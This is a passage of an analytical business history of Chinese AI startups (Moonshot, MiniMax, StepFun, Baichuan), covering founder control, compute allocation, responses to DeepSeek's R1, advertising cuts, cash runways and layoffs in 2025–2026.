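The lack of targets also caused problems. A former employee who went back to a large company told Liu about arriving some mornings without knowing what to do, and said that nobody necessarily told employees whether their work was good. Another employee had seen at least three experienced recruits from large companies fail to settle in. Most of the staff Liu asked were cautious about whether the arrangement could survive growth from 300 people to 3,000.

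### Chips and people

Yang also kept Moonshot small because he wanted a high ratio of chips to people. Researchers test ideas by training models, so they compete for the same machines. Suppose a company has 2,000 chips left for experiments after its main training run, and a typical experiment takes 1,000 chip-days (a chip-day is one chip working for one day). With 50 researchers, each has 40 chips and gets a result in 25 days, while with 200 researchers, each has 10 chips and waits 100 days. The company completes about two experiments a day either way, but each researcher in the smaller group gets results four times as often.

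With chips scarce, the extra 150 people would have to choose much better experiments to justify their salaries. When money is short, a company that thinks this way will cut people or advertising before it cuts computing.

The argument is weaker for work that depends more on people's attention than on chips, such as talking to customers or reading through a model's harmful answers. A company that hires according to its supply of chips may have too few people for this work.

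### Pace and hours

Liu concludes that Moonshot did not depend on extreme hours. Staff got up when they liked, did not clock in and did not have to stay until dawn. But the same article describes a recent graduate who had to work as algorithm designer, systems engineer and data curator at once, and whose sleep schedule collapsed as he watched training dashboards for hundreds of hours. One of the first employees described checking the dashboards first thing every morning as a ritual during major training runs, and Liu writes of "sleepless tension" among everyone who had helped deliver a flagship model.

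These accounts are compatible if work intensified around training runs and marketing campaigns and returned to normal in between. TOP创新区研究院's *300人的月之暗面，只有一层楼，没有一个部门* (2026) describes a photograph that circulated in the summer of 2026, showing four or five people around two tables pushed together, late at night, a few days before Moonshot released its K3 model. The photograph fits this explanation, but one night before a launch is poor evidence about a normal week. Moonshot didn't record attendance, so even its managers would have had trouble giving average working hours.

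Reliable reporting on hours is scarcer for the other three companies, though there is a little more on how the work was changing. MiniMax stated in its 2025 annual report that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, supported nearly 90% of its employees in work including software development, recruitment and marketing. At Moonshot, a product employee told Liu that he commanded "an army" of them. Neither company has shown that the agents shortened anyone's working day, and employees who finish sooner may simply be given more work.

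### What the access could show

Moonshot gave Liu unusual freedom. Liu could attend any meeting that did not involve trade secrets and interview any willing employee, and nobody refused. Moonshot did not pay for the article or edit it. The article includes unflattering details, among them tears, failed projects and a former employee's complaint.

The article's limits matter more for the decisions covered here. Meetings on training plans would often have involved trade secrets. Liu chose not to approach the co-founders, so the article can't show how they argued with one another or who first proposed to stop advertising. Moonshot's only instruction to Liu was to "protect everyone", and Liu avoided questions that seemed too sensitive or hurtful.

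The timing of Liu's reporting also favoured the company, because Moonshot was breaking its own records for revenue and valuation, and most of those interviewed had stayed through the bad months. People who stay through a crisis at a company that then succeeds are likely to remember the crisis as a test of character. The employees also appear under single English names, so other reporters can't easily check their stories, and Rui Ma's English translation summarises some passages instead of translating them.

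Liu is therefore most reliable on what dozens of people could see, such as the missing titles and the frequent job changes. The claim that every change of strategy came from "respect for facts" is one employee's interpretation. Liu lists several of those changes, including a move from consumers to businesses and back, and says that not all of them stand up to scrutiny.

### The arbitration over Yang's earlier company

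Liu's article also doesn't mention the dispute that led some investors to see Yang as a risk. In 2024, five investors in Recurrent AI brought an arbitration claim over missing waivers (formal agreements by investors to give up contractual rights). This outline of the case comes from Caixin Global's machine-generated summary. Arbitration is normally private, so outsiders can't read the contracts or the evidence.

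The filing shows that five investors were unhappy enough to bring a claim, but not that Yang broke an agreement or that Recurrent AI's investors lost money because he left. The five may have had a real grievance, though they also had an obvious reason to want a share of a company that had become so valuable.

Whatever the merits of the dispute, Recurrent AI's investors had backed a founder who then moved to another company. Moonshot's investors faced the same risk, perhaps a greater one, because they had paid for Yang's technical judgment long before there was much revenue. Its employees were also at risk, since their share options would lose much of their value if he left. A claim from an earlier company could also take up the founder's time or frighten off a new investor, but there is no good evidence that either happened at Moonshot. In the months around the dispute, the company increased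 its advertising, released a reasoning model and closed two overseas apps, but the pressures described earlier explain those decisions without the dispute.

### Yan Junjie's control of MiniMax

In its December 2025 listing filing, MiniMax named Yan as founder, chairman, chief executive and chief technology officer. He led the board that supervised him as chief executive, and he also held the company's most senior technical role.

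Yan's votes made his position secure. Lei Diwang (2026) reported in June that a trust Yan set up for his own benefit owned almost all of Alpha EXP, which held 19.96% of MiniMax's shares and, at ten votes per share, 59.98% of the votes. Yan also controlled other companies that held MiniMax shares. If they still held the shares listed in the filing, he controlled about 71% of the votes with about 25% of the shares. On a short list of reserved matters, every share has one vote, so the other shareholders could outvote him.

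In the filing, MiniMax also describes some checks on Yan. Three of its nine directors are independent. Directors may not vote on transactions in which they have a conflict of interest, and controlling shareholders may not vote at shareholders' meetings on deals in which they have a material interest. An independent director chairs each board committee, though Yan sits on the one that deals with pay. These rules protect small shareholders from a founder who might enrich himself at their expense, but they do much less to protect them from his honest mistakes, such as choosing the wrong model to train.

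At a results meeting in August 2026, Yan said that MiniMax divided its computing power according to each model's stage of development, the needs of the business and the gain from a little more computing (第一财经, *上半年收入超去年全年，MiniMax创始人：下一阶段拼速度和决策*, 2026). Text models had priority and received about four times as much training capacity as video models.

Under the marginal rule, a company moves chips from video to text as long as the next chip would do more good in text, and stops when it would do equal good in either. A four-to-one split can satisfy this rule even if video is very valuable, because the first chips given to a project usually help more than the last. However, nobody knows the return on a large training run before paying for it. Small experiments help, but much is still a matter of judgment.

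Yan seemed to agree. He said that speed mattered in the short term, but that a company's long-term success would depend on defining the problem correctly and choosing the right path. Training involved too many choices, such as model size and the use of reinforcement learning, for every company to end up in the same place. On this view, MiniMax's most valuable asset was the judgment of the people making those choices, and Yan made the final decisions. He gave investors his criteria but did not describe a case in which a colleague had changed his mind, so MiniMax, which has published the best accounts of the four companies, remains the hardest to judge on who could object. Its staff were young, like Moonshot's, with an average age of 29 according to Deep News' *Another AI Unicorn Rushes for Hong Kong IPO* (2025), and many probably had little experience of working elsewhere.

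### Jiang Daxin and the Megvii group at StepFun

StepFun's early recruits talk more about Jiang himself than about his plans. One recruit, who had worked in the internet industry for nearly twenty years, had never heard of StepFun when a former colleague arranged a meeting in the summer of 2023. He told Huxiu that Jiang talked with him for two or three hours, mildly and without hurrying to persuade him, and that every point was about a concrete problem. He decided to join almost at once. The company was then working in a shared WeWork office to save money.

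StepFun had attractions besides Jiang. An engineer who joined that December remembered hearing that the company had chips and that Zhang Xiangyu worked there. Zhang co-authored ResNet, a neural network design that transformed image recognition. He and most of StepFun's core algorithm team came from Megvii, a Chinese face-recognition company. The head of data came from Microsoft, where he had led Bing's core search team.

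Megvii's co-founder Yin Qi helped plan StepFun's strategy and design its organisation from 2023, although he held no post there until he became chairman in January 2026. Jiang ran the company, but many of its most important researchers had a longer history with Yin than with him. It is unclear how much Yin decided before 2026. Huxiu's account of his early role dates from November 2026, after he had become chairman, when that role was a convenient way to present his appointment as continuity.

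From the start, Jiang wanted to move from models that handle one kind of data to models that handle several, then to a single model that both understands and generates them, and finally to a "world model" that can represent how its surroundings behave. He kept to this plan while StepFun's consumer products changed constantly. A person who had worked on its chat assistant said the app went from version 1.0 to 5.0 in about half a year, and that its purpose changed along with the versions. Teams merged and reporting lines moved at each change of direction.

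Zhang Xinhao, the former partner responsible for consumer products, said in June 2026 that StepFun existed to improve its model, and that people in product and business roles could do almost nothing to raise the limit of the model's intelligence. He had left a year earlier to start his own company and may have been justifying that decision. But his explanation fits the fact that StepFun kept changing its app while leaving its research plan alone, and Jiang seems to have protected the research, which he knew best.

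### Wang Xiaochuan and Baixiaoying

Baichuan's chat app, Baixiaoying, came out in May 2024, during the price war. Wang had spent much of his career running a search engine, so a consumer product that answered questions should have suited him. Staff say he kept raising questions about it without answering them, and that the app never had more than 5,000 daily users. That year Kimi passed 20 million monthly users.

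A founder who asks open questions may be doing the job well, since product teams often need room to find their own solution, and Moonshot's staff praised their freedom. But if only the founder can decide and does not, the team can't commit to one kind of user or abandon the rest. The accounts from Baichuan's staff point to that problem, though they come from people explaining a failure, and Wang would probably describe the same meetings differently. Baixiaoying also entered a market where Doubao and Kimi were paying to acquire millions of users, and even a decisive founder might have failed there.

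Wang later admitted that he had opened too many business lines. Huxiu reports that in 2025, as Baichuan concentrated further on medicine, he told all staff in a letter that the company should reduce superfluous activity. His admission supports part of the staff's story, because a founder with too many projects has little time to settle the questions in any of them. It also shows that nobody at Baichuan had stopped him from opening those lines.

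### Fast corrections and long errors

The main argument for letting one person or a small group decide is speed. Moonshot suspended its advertising within weeks of DeepSeek's release, while a large company might have spent those weeks consulting the departments that stood to lose their budgets. StepFun moved even earlier. At MiniMax, Yan could move computing power from video to text without persuading the head of a video division.

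The same people had made the decisions that needed correcting. Data for July 2024 showed Kimi's weak retention, but Moonshot spent much more on advertising that autumn. Stopping in December, when StepFun did, would have saved Moonshot about two months' spending, an amount it could survive losing. That is 100 million yuan ($14 million) at the third-quarter rate of 50 million yuan a month, or about 400 million yuan ($56 million) at the October rate.

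The founders seem to have corrected their mistakes faster when the evidence was clear and came quickly. K2's engineers could compare two architectures in small experiments and see which was better. Advertising results were harder to interpret, because user numbers rose even as many users left, and a founder who believed in the data flywheel could always expect the benefit to come later. Wang's extra business lines may have been harder still to judge, since a new line can look promising for a long time before it has to earn money. Concentrated control works well when results are quick and hard to dispute, but when they are slow, a company needs someone with the authority to stop a project. At Moonshot and Baichuan, only the founders clearly had that authority.

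Moonshot expanded its advertising after raising $1 billion, and Baichuan released Baixiaoying seven months after announcing $300 million in funding, so fear for survival does not convincingly explain the original mistakes. Both founders had money and recent success, and few people around them could refuse them.

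## DeepSeek's release in January 2025 and the first responses

In 2024 Moonshot's founders kept buying advertisements even though data showed that many of Kimi's users did not stay. In January 2025 DeepSeek's app overtook Kimi within weeks, with almost no marketing. DeepSeek had started the price war eight months earlier with its cheap V2 model. By mid-February Moonshot had suspended its advertising campaigns.

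### What DeepSeek released

DeepSeek released a free chat app on 11 January and its R1 model on 20 January. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers and so does better at mathematics and programming. DeepSeek trained it largely by reinforcement learning, with very few labelled examples, and said it came close to OpenAI's o1 at a lower cost, according to Huanqiu's *锚定AI普惠“新坐标* (2025).

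DeepSeek also published R1's weights and a technical report, and allowed commercial use. A company with enough chips could run the model itself and pay DeepSeek nothing. API customers paid 4 yuan per million tokens of uncached input and 16 yuan per million tokens of output. According to a Chinese newspaper's comparison from 14 February 2025, OpenAI charged the equivalent of 110 and 438 yuan for o1, about 27 times as much.

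The app attracted little notice in its first week. Its growth came after R1.

| Date (2025) | Measure | DeepSeek app |
|---|---|---|
| 13–19 January | Downloads in the week | about 285,000 |
| 31 January | Daily users | 22.15 million |
| 9 February | Total downloads | over 110 million |
| By 9 February | Daily users | over 30 million |
| Peak week | Weekly users | up to 97 million |

The download and weekly figures are from the data firm QuestMobile, reported in The Asia Business Daily's *Chinese DeepSeek surpasses 110 million cumulative downloads within one month of launch*. The January count of daily users is from TrendForce's *China’s DeepSeek Hits 20M Daily Active Users, Reaching 40% of ChatGPT’s Base* (2025). The February count is from Huxiu, which also reports that DeepSeek spent almost nothing on marketing.

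### Whether users have to be bought

Moonshot reportedly paid 30 yuan for each registered user on Bilibili in autumn 2024. At that price, 110 million users would have cost 3.3 billion yuan, or about $450 million. The comparison somewhat favors DeepSeek, because a download is not quite equivalent to a registered user. Even so, the sum is more than twice the roughly 1.5 billion yuan that China's ten leading AI apps had together spent on advertising since Moonshot began its heavy campaigns, according to KrASIA's *Forget the price wars* (2025).

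Jiang Daxin of StepFun drew the strongest conclusion, telling an interviewer in May 2025 that DeepSeek had disproved the logic of buying users. StepFun had ended its own large-scale advertising the previous December, so he had reason to welcome that conclusion. In *StepAI Announces Key AI Model Developments* (Zhang, 2025), he also cites ChatGPT and "Nezha, and Black Wukong", apparently the animated film and the video game, as evidence that hits no longer depend on the old methods. These are all enormous successes, so they don't show how many good products failed because nobody heard of them.

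Moonshot released k1.5, a reasoning model that could also work with images, on the same day as R1. Moonshot had been among the first of the tigers to build a model of this type, but k1.5 drew little attention, according to Pandaily's *Under DeepSeek’s Impact, Moonshot AI Significantly Reduces Marketing Budget*. DeepSeek, by contrast, got 30 million daily users. R1 had published weights, a very low price and the surprise of a small Chinese lab matching OpenAI, and no startup could count on repeating all of that.

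Distribution still mattered. On 31 January, the three AI apps with the most daily users in the world were ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Doubao, which ByteDance had been promoting through Douyin. But DeepSeek showed that a startup could not secure its position by spending money to acquire users. Moonshot had spent more than a year building its audience, and DeepSeek's free app passed it in less than a month.

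R1 also made large companies a bigger threat to Kimi. Tencent had treated AI models as a defensive investment, and its assistant, Yuanbao, had few users. The data firm DataEye estimated Yuanbao's iPhone downloads at 1.18 million as of the third quarter of 2024, against 30.16 million for Kimi. After the Lunar New Year at the end of January, Tencent quickly put DeepSeek's model into Yuanbao, according to a report on the Chinese portal NetEase. A company with a huge audience and a mediocre model had been a manageable competitor until R1 let it have a very good model for the cost of running it.

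### Whether a closed, middling model can be sold

R1 did more lasting damage to the idea that a startup could train a reasonably good model, keep its weights private and sell access. Suppose a customer can buy R1's output for 16 yuan per million tokens and thinks a closed model's better answers are worth another q yuan. The most that customer will pay for the closed model is

16 + q.

If the closed model is no better than R1, q is zero and the startup can't charge more than 16 yuan, however much it spent on training. The price may fall further, because any cloud company can run R1 without having paid to train it. The startup still has to recover its training costs from the same market.

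A startup could escape this by making q large, either by building a better general model or by selling something R1 did not offer, such as video, speech, medical expertise or software fitted to a particular device. It could also stop training large models and sell services built on DeepSeek's. 01.AI, one of the other two tigers, stopped training models with more than a trillion parameters and began installing DeepSeek's models for businesses. Kai-Fu Lee said he wanted to be the first tiger to embrace DeepSeek fully.

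None of the four companies went that far.

### Moonshot stops advertising

Moonshot paused its advertisements on several Android channels and ended its partnerships with outside advertising platforms. Pandaily, citing the Chinese outlet Jiemian, reports that staff heard the reasons were "external factors and internal strategic changes". The company did not comment publicly.

That explanation is too vague to test. Zhang, writing for TMTPost on 19 February, gives one that is more specific and more flattering to Moonshot. People familiar with the decision told the outlet that enthusiasm for DeepSeek had made the public curious about AI apps, that Kimi was gaining users without paying for them, and that Moonshot therefore had less need to advertise.

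Kimi may have seen such a rise for a few weeks, but by September it had lost more than half its users. A company confident of natural growth might also have trimmed its budget and watched the results before ending whole partnerships. Zhang adds that the pause was unsurprising because Moonshot had launched nothing new in recent months, but it had released k1.5 only a month earlier.

The economics of advertising had changed for a simpler reason, which was that each user who stayed could now cost more to acquire. If Moonshot paid 30 yuan for each new user and one in ten stayed, each lasting user cost 300 yuan. The one-in-ten rate is only an illustration, as Moonshot has not published its retention. If a free and better-known rival halved the share who stayed, the cost rose to 600 yuan, and Moonshot still had no paid plan to earn it back. This would have justified the cut in advertising whether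 or not Kimi was gaining users without advertising at the time.

A change in investors' priorities also forced Moonshot to cut its advertising, according to Caixin Global's machine-generated summary of a profile of Yang Zhilin. DeepSeek had moved their attention from user growth back to the capability of the best models, the summary says. Moonshot therefore had much less reason to pay for new users.

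This account fits the timing better than natural growth does, and it doesn't require Moonshot to have been short of money. It also explains why several companies cut back on advertising at around the same time. According to Zhang, all six tigers except StepFun had recently reduced or paused their advertising, and StepFun had already made its main cut.

### From K1 to K2

Moonshot's team reviewed its position after DeepSeek's success. A person familiar with the matter told Jiemian that the team concluded it should focus on making its underlying models as good as any in the world, and that it might retrain them. The team would still look for openings in applications, possibly including an agent for long research tasks modelled on Deep Research, which OpenAI had released that February.

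Yang then dropped the K1 series, to which k1.5 belonged, and put the company's resources into K2, a much larger model.

K1 was not an obvious failure. Moonshot had presented its first reasoning model in November, two months before R1, and had already chosen the right method, reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning improves an existing model, called the base model, and a weak base limits the gains. DeepSeek had trained R1 on top of V3, a strong base model released in December. If Moonshot's base was weaker, another round of reinforcement learning would have been a poor way to catch up. The talk of retraining suggests that the team saw it this way, although neither account of the review includes the technical argument.

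The decision left Moonshot without a new flagship for five months while its app was losing users. K2, with a trillion parameters and published weights, came out in July 2025. Five months without advertising offset some of the cost, saving about 250 million yuan at the rate Moonshot spent in the third quarter of 2024, or about a billion at the October rate. DeepSeek reported that the computing for V3's training cost $5.576 million, or roughly 41 million yuan. Moonshot's bill was surely higher, because K2 was larger than V3 and DeepSeek's figure leaves out salaries and earlier experiments. Still, even the smaller saving would have covered six training runs at V3's reported cost.

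A Moonshot researcher explained the preference for models over product polish in a blog post after K2's release, which Kellogg (2025) quotes in English translation in *Bluesky Thread*. The researcher had heard rumours that some large companies hid dozens of models and countless hand-built workflows behind a single chat window. This was cheaper than building one very capable model and made sense for a company that put its product first. The researcher argued that a startup doing the same would become mediocre and could not compete with large companies, which had product managers "polishing every button".

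A researcher made this argument for research at a moment of success, but it matches what had happened to Kimi, whose lead in reading long texts lasted only days. Copying a leading model takes months and a lot of computing power, unless its owner publishes the weights, as Moonshot did with K2.

### StepFun turns to phones and cars

StepFun kept training its own models instead of connecting its app to DeepSeek's. By May 2025 it had released 22, covering text, images, speech and video. "We have no fear," Jiang told AsianFin that month. He promised a full reasoning model, Step R1, within two or three months.

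He planned three lines of research for StepFun: using reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning of its base models, building a single model that both understood and generated images, and developing agents that acted in the physical world, in cars and eventually in humanoid robots. The second came from the plan he had set out when the company began. He said few Chinese companies were as committed to covering every kind of data, and R1, which worked in text, did not compete in that area.

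StepFun worked with the phone maker OPPO, the carmaker Geely and the robot maker Zhiyuan. Phone makers and carmakers already have customers and can offer them a model without buying advertisements, which solved a problem that StepFun's own apps had not. In February 2025, StepFun and Geely published the weights of two jointly developed models, one for generating video and one for spoken conversation. *StepFun and Geely Auto open-source large models to global developers* (Wang, 2025), a China Daily report, places the release among a series of open models led by R1. DeepSeek may have influenced the decision to publish, but StepFun and Geely can hardly have developed both models from start to finish in the four weeks after R1's release.

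By early 2026 StepFun's models were on more than 42 million phones, according to the company. Its own app had about half a million monthly users that June. Not everyone whose phone contains a model uses it, but the gap is so wide that other companies' devices were clearly StepFun's better route to the public. This route made StepFun dependent on phone makers, who chose which model to install and had a say in what it could do. Most owners of the phones had probably never heard of StepFun.

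Jiang's argument for devices partly resembled the data flywheel idea. He said phones and AI glasses could collect information about their users' surroundings, which would help models understand context, and that applications would supply data to improve the models. StepFun had already tested a version of this with Maopaoya, whose role-play chats did little for the model. Data from a camera or a car may well be more useful, but in May 2025 this was still unproven.

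### MiniMax had already changed course

MiniMax published the weights of its MiniMax-01 models on 15 January, five days before DeepSeek released R1. One was a text model with 456 billion parameters that could process up to four million tokens at once. R1 cannot have influenced the timing, though DeepSeek's V3, released in December, may have.

Yan Junjie gave his reasons in interviews that January. He said the Chinese AI industry had "a massive misconception" that more users make a model improve faster, so companies were spending enormous sums on traffic. He wanted MiniMax to have a technology brand because he thought advances in technology drove the industry more than anything else. He told the Chinese outlet LatePost that if he could start again, he would publish his models from the first day. The Korea Times' *Open-source models and fresh funding* (2025) also quotes the remark.

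MiniMax spent $87.0 million on selling and distribution in 2024, nearly three times its revenue. That spending fell 40.3% to $51.9 million in 2025, according to company results carried by the Malaysian outlet Kosmo. MiniMax's filing shows that average monthly users rose from 19.1 million in 2024 to 27.6 million in the first nine months of 2025, while paying users rose from about 650,000 to almost 1.8 million.

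MiniMax credits natural growth and recommendations from users, as Moonshot's insiders did. In MiniMax's case, the numbers support this explanation, because users increased as the spending fell, but they do not prove it. Some of the 2025 users may have come through advertisements bought in 2024, and most of MiniMax's revenue came from outside mainland China, where it was not competing with Doubao in the same way. Kimi, Moonshot's free chat assistant, had neither advantage and competed directly with DeepSeek in the same country and for the same tasks.

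In June MiniMax released M1, a large reasoning model. Fortune (2025) reported that the company said it had spent only $534,700 renting computing power to train it, less than one percent of what MiniMax spent on selling the previous year. That sum leaves out the more expensive part of the work, which was developing the text model released in January that M1 was built on. On the day of M1's release, Yan wrote online that for the first time he felt the mountain could be climbed. People's Daily (2025) described MiniMax as one of the few startups still developing base models and said its goal was to stay in the race.

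MiniMax had already chosen its direction before DeepSeek's release. The release made that choice, which might have looked eccentric in December 2024, much easier to defend to investors.

### Baichuan chooses medicine

Baichuan was the only one of the four to give up competing in general models. In early March 2025 it dismissed its financial services team and told the South China Morning Post that it wanted to "concentrate resources and focus on our core medical businesses". Wang Xiaochuan made the same argument in his letter to staff about reducing superfluous activity.

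Baichuan had also given a technical reason. *Baichuan-M1* (2025), the company's paper on a series of medical models, argues that few models specialise in medicine because the knowledge is complex and good data is scarce. Most developers train a general model further on medical text, but Baichuan designed its series for medicine. The paper appeared in February, and a model series takes months to prepare and train, so Wang must have committed serious resources to medicine before R1 existed.

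Some of Wang's investors objected because they had bought into a general model company, and medicine was a narrower prospect. Employees said Baichuan had turned to medicine because its general models had already fallen behind, rather than to focus the company. If they were right, Baichuan's position in general models was weak before R1, and R1 removed any remaining reason to defend it.

Wang's reasons and the employees' are compatible. A founder who believes in medicine can act on that belief more easily if he also knows his general models are losing. The employees' account helps explain why Baichuan stopped competing in general models while Moonshot, which R1 had embarrassed more publicly, continued.

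Baichuan's protection from competition in medicine depended on how much it gained by specialising. R1's weights were free, and any hospital supplier could train the model further on medical records. If the result was nearly as good as Baichuan's model, the company would face the same competition in a smaller market. Baichuan could charge for the difference if medical work needed data and testing that general developers would not bother with. Each improvement in free general models raised the standard Baichuan had to beat.

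### How close any of them was to running out of money

In an article on DeepSeek's success, The Information wrote that the six startups were "facing a real test for survival". The available figures do not suggest that any of the four companies was about to go bankrupt.

Baichuan's co-founder Ru Liyun described five tiers of companies by runway and put Baichuan in the tier with more than 48 months. No published accounts support his claim. Halving a company's losses doubles its runway, so the figure may reflect Baichuan's cuts as much as the money it started with.

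Pandaily reports that Moonshot had cash reserves of close to 10 billion yuan, about $1.4 billion, in February 2025. The figure looks too high because it seems to leave out nearly two years of spending on training, salaries and advertising. Moonshot had raised just over 11 billion yuan, of which nearly $200 million had reportedly become computing vouchers, which would leave about 9.6 billion yuan before any of that spending. Even with half the reported reserves, Moonshot could have kept going for more than two and a half years if it was spending as fast as MiniMax did in 2024, about 1.9 billion yuan a year.

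According to its filing, MiniMax held about $314 million at the end of 2023, signed agreements to raise another $654 million in March 2024 and used $260.7 million that year. If all the new money arrived in 2024, it began 2025 with around $700 million, enough for 32 months at the 2024 rate. Yicai Global reported that it had almost $1.1 billion by the end of September 2025. It was still making losses, so it must have raised more. StepFun's cash is not public, but it had closed a round of several hundred million dollars a month before R1's release.

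These runways assume that spending stays the same, but MiniMax's cash burn had quadrupled in 2024, and any company that meant to keep up with the best models had to expect something similar. A company with three years of cash at its current spending could therefore depend on investors' opinion of it within a year.

That dependence was the more urgent danger in early 2025. Investors had begun to compare every model with DeepSeek's. Moonshot was competing with DeepSeek for recruits, and a lower valuation would have made its staff's options worth less. The researchers also valued reputation for its own sake. Grace Shao, an analyst quoted by The Korea Times, thought that founders of this generation wanted to prove that Chinese companies could innovate, and that they were more excited by developers abroad using their work than by the income from any one project. The Moonshot researcher quoted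 by Kellogg listed reputation first among the reasons for publishing K2's weights.

Moonshot cut advertising that no longer impressed people and spent more on its next model, as a company does when it fears being forgotten. A company that expects to run out of cash instead cuts its largest expense, which for these companies was usually training, and takes any work that pays soon. MiniMax and StepFun also kept training base models, and StepFun did not return to the custom projects that Jiang had ruled out in 2024.

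By Ru's account, Baichuan had one of the longer runways, even though its retreat looks more like that of a company saving money. MiniMax had a shorter runway on these rough figures but kept competing in general-purpose models. The employees' complaint about Baichuan's models explains this difference better than cash does.

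## Layoffs, closed products and departing staff, 2025 to 2026

Baichuan dissolved its financial services team on 3 March 2025 as it narrowed its focus to medicine, and the team's members signed departure agreements the same day, according to TechNode, citing a report by 36Kr. StepFun had also cut back three months earlier, but it moved most of the team behind its companion app, Maopaoya, to its chat assistant, Yuewen.

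Baichuan laid off staff when it cut back a line of business, whereas StepFun gave staff new work when it did the same. The table lists layoffs, reassignments and resignations separately, since the resignations may have had other causes. It combines TechNode's report with Huxiu's history of StepFun and *"Four Tigers" Fate Divides* (2025), an issue of AI Proem, a newsletter about Chinese AI.

| Date | Company | Event | Kind |
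|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Baichuan | Co-founder Hong Tao leaves, citing personal reasons | Resignation |
| December 2024 | StepFun | Most of Maopaoya's team joins Yuewen | Transfer |
| 19 February 2025 | Baichuan | Prompt engineering team joins the algorithm division | Transfer |
| 3 March 2025 | Baichuan | Financial services team signs departure agreements | Layoff |
| June 2025 | StepFun | Duan Nan and part of the video team leave; product partner Zhang Xinhao leaves at about the same time | Departures |
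| July 2025 | Baichuan | News breaks that co-founder Xie Jian is leaving | Departure, no reason given |
| September 2025 | StepFun | Maopaoya shuts down | Closed product |

### Baichuan

Prompt engineers write and test the instructions that steer a model without retraining it. A company building medical models still needs that work, so Baichuan could reassign them. The finance team served business customers in another industry, and what it knew about them probably wouldn't help much in selling to hospitals.

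In its public response, Baichuan promised to expand its medical services with a leaner team. It also pointed to an AI paediatrician developed with Beijing Children's Hospital, which doctors were already using in expert consultations on difficult cases. TechNode's summary of the statement doesn't include the number of people who left or the terms on which they left.

A departure agreement is formally milder than a dismissal, but under China's Labour Contract Law, an employer that proposes one still owes about one month's pay for each year of service. Baichuan was not yet two years old, so the law required it to pay each employee about two months' pay at most, which made closing the team cheap. Baichuan closed it in one day, which suggests that management had prepared the papers beforehand.

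Press reports also said that Baichuan had stopped training base models and that its headcount had fallen to no more than 300. That figure does not show how many people were dismissed and how many resigned. If Baichuan did stop training base models, some model researchers lost the work they had joined to do, even if they kept their jobs.

Hong Tao left a month before DeepSeek released R1, so the release cannot explain his departure. Xie Jian left after Wang Xiaochuan had narrowed the company to medicine. If Xie wanted to build general models, that would have been a reason to leave, but the newsletter AI Proem had no details of his motive. It said his exit might be "the beginning of the end" for Baichuan as a serious developer of large language models. That was a fairly safe prediction by July 2025, because Wang had already largely stopped competing to build them.

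If co-founder Ru Liyun's estimate of its runway was even roughly right, Baichuan could have stayed solvent that spring without dismissing its finance team. The team's members lost their jobs because Wang had opened more business lines than the company needed.

### StepFun

StepFun's Maopaoya app closed nine months after its advertising stopped, and a few people stayed to keep it running until then. According to Huxiu, the team had concluded that it needed better training methods and more suitable uses for the product, but it never got to try many of them. StepFun decided in March 2025 to give up the app but did not shut it down until September.

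The people who had moved to Yuewen, which StepFun later renamed after itself, found no settled plan there either. They worked on reasoning features, then voice chat, and kept looking for another direction as the app went through five versions in about half a year, or roughly one every six weeks. Measuring whether people still use an app a month after installing it takes a month, which leaves about two weeks to interpret the result and design and build the next version. The team must often have started on a new version before it knew whether the last one had worked.

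This pace can be reasonable when a company is searching for a product and each attempt is cheap. It is harder on staff when the app's purpose also changes, because what they learned about one group of users may not apply to the next.

StepFun also lost research staff in June 2025. Duan Nan, who held the senior title of Tech Fellow and was initially responsible for the video generation model, left with some core members of the video team. Their departure affected a part of Jiang Daxin's research plan that StepFun had not abandoned. Huxiu reports that people outside the company began to question whether it had the resources to carry out the plan.

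Huxiu reports that StepFun's staff shrank during 2025 but gives no number. Caixin's *独家｜阶跃星辰回购离职员工期权引发诉讼* (2026), a report on former staff who sued the company, says most of those involved left during StepFun's difficult period in 2025, some by choice and some not. StepFun therefore pushed some people out, though no single event there resembles what happened at Baichuan on 3 March.

In early 2026 Jiang said that StepFun had more than 500 people, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Moonshot had about 300. Either the reduction was modest or StepFun had hired again by then, perhaps to work on devices, since it released its own phone that October.

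### Moonshot and MiniMax

There is little documentation of layoffs at Moonshot or MiniMax. Moonshot made at least two decisions that could have led to job losses. It stopped updating its overseas apps Ohai and Noisee in 2024, and it suspended advertising in 2025. The advertising buyer in Liu Mo's article retrained for product work, but the article is based mostly on people who stayed, so colleagues who could not make that change would be missing from it.

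Moonshot's lack of formal departments also makes cuts harder to see. When Baichuan dissolved a named team on a particular date, a reporter could confirm it. Moonshot can end a project and let its staff gradually move to other work or leave, with no single event to report. A company with 300 staff could lose 30 this way over a year and replace them without any visible change.

MiniMax's accounts do not show whether it dismissed marketing staff. Its selling and distribution costs fell by about 40% in 2025, but much of that spending had gone to outside advertising platforms. MiniMax also kept its main consumer apps, Talkie and Xingye, so it had less reason than StepFun to break up a product team.

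Some people may have lost their jobs at Moonshot and MiniMax, but both companies continued more of the work that mattered to them, and MiniMax had a growing number of paying users.

### Why product staff were more exposed

The data flywheel theory had justified hiring StepFun's product staff. When their own results and DeepSeek's success weakened that theory, StepFun lost much of its reason to employ them. The company could drop any particular app, but without its own models it would have nothing distinctive to put in an app or sell to a phone maker.

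Zhang Xinhao later remarked that product staff could hardly raise the limit of a model's intelligence, which shows how such a company ranks its staff. That ranking is easy to dispute, because a good product team finds out what a model is for, and StepFun's high score on LiveBench did not bring users to Yuewen. Still, a founder who believes the next model will solve the product's problems will protect the researchers first.

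Bad results also show up sooner in product work than in research. An app's user numbers arrive every day, and anyone can compare them with Doubao's. A research project can go months without clearly failing, and a company can treat a disappointing model as a step towards the next one, which protects weak research as well as research worth continuing.

Experienced model researchers were also harder to replace, and option plans reflect this. In *AI企业出海（五）* (2026), a guide for Chinese AI companies expanding abroad, the law firm Han Kun describes share options as the main tool for keeping key researchers. It notes that AI companies tend to tie the awards to patents or research milestones, whereas older industries use financial targets. A product manager's work on maintaining and redesigning an app would not meet those research conditions.

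Researchers' jobs were safer only while their work stayed close to the company's main model. Baichuan's prompt engineers had a place in the algorithm division, but its general-model researchers could not count on one once the company specialised. At StepFun, video generation competed with other kinds of model for chips, though there is no evidence that Duan left for this reason. Researchers who left generally had better options. AI Proem reported in July 2025 that China's large technology companies were still recruiting and developing their own models after R1.

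Only a few people's next moves are known. Zhang Xinhao started his own company, and the former Moonshot employee who complained to Liu about having no clear targets had returned to a large company. There is no good record of what the Baichuan finance team and most of those who left StepFun did next. The terms of the former StepFun employees' stock options are now before the courts.

### The options StepFun gave its early staff

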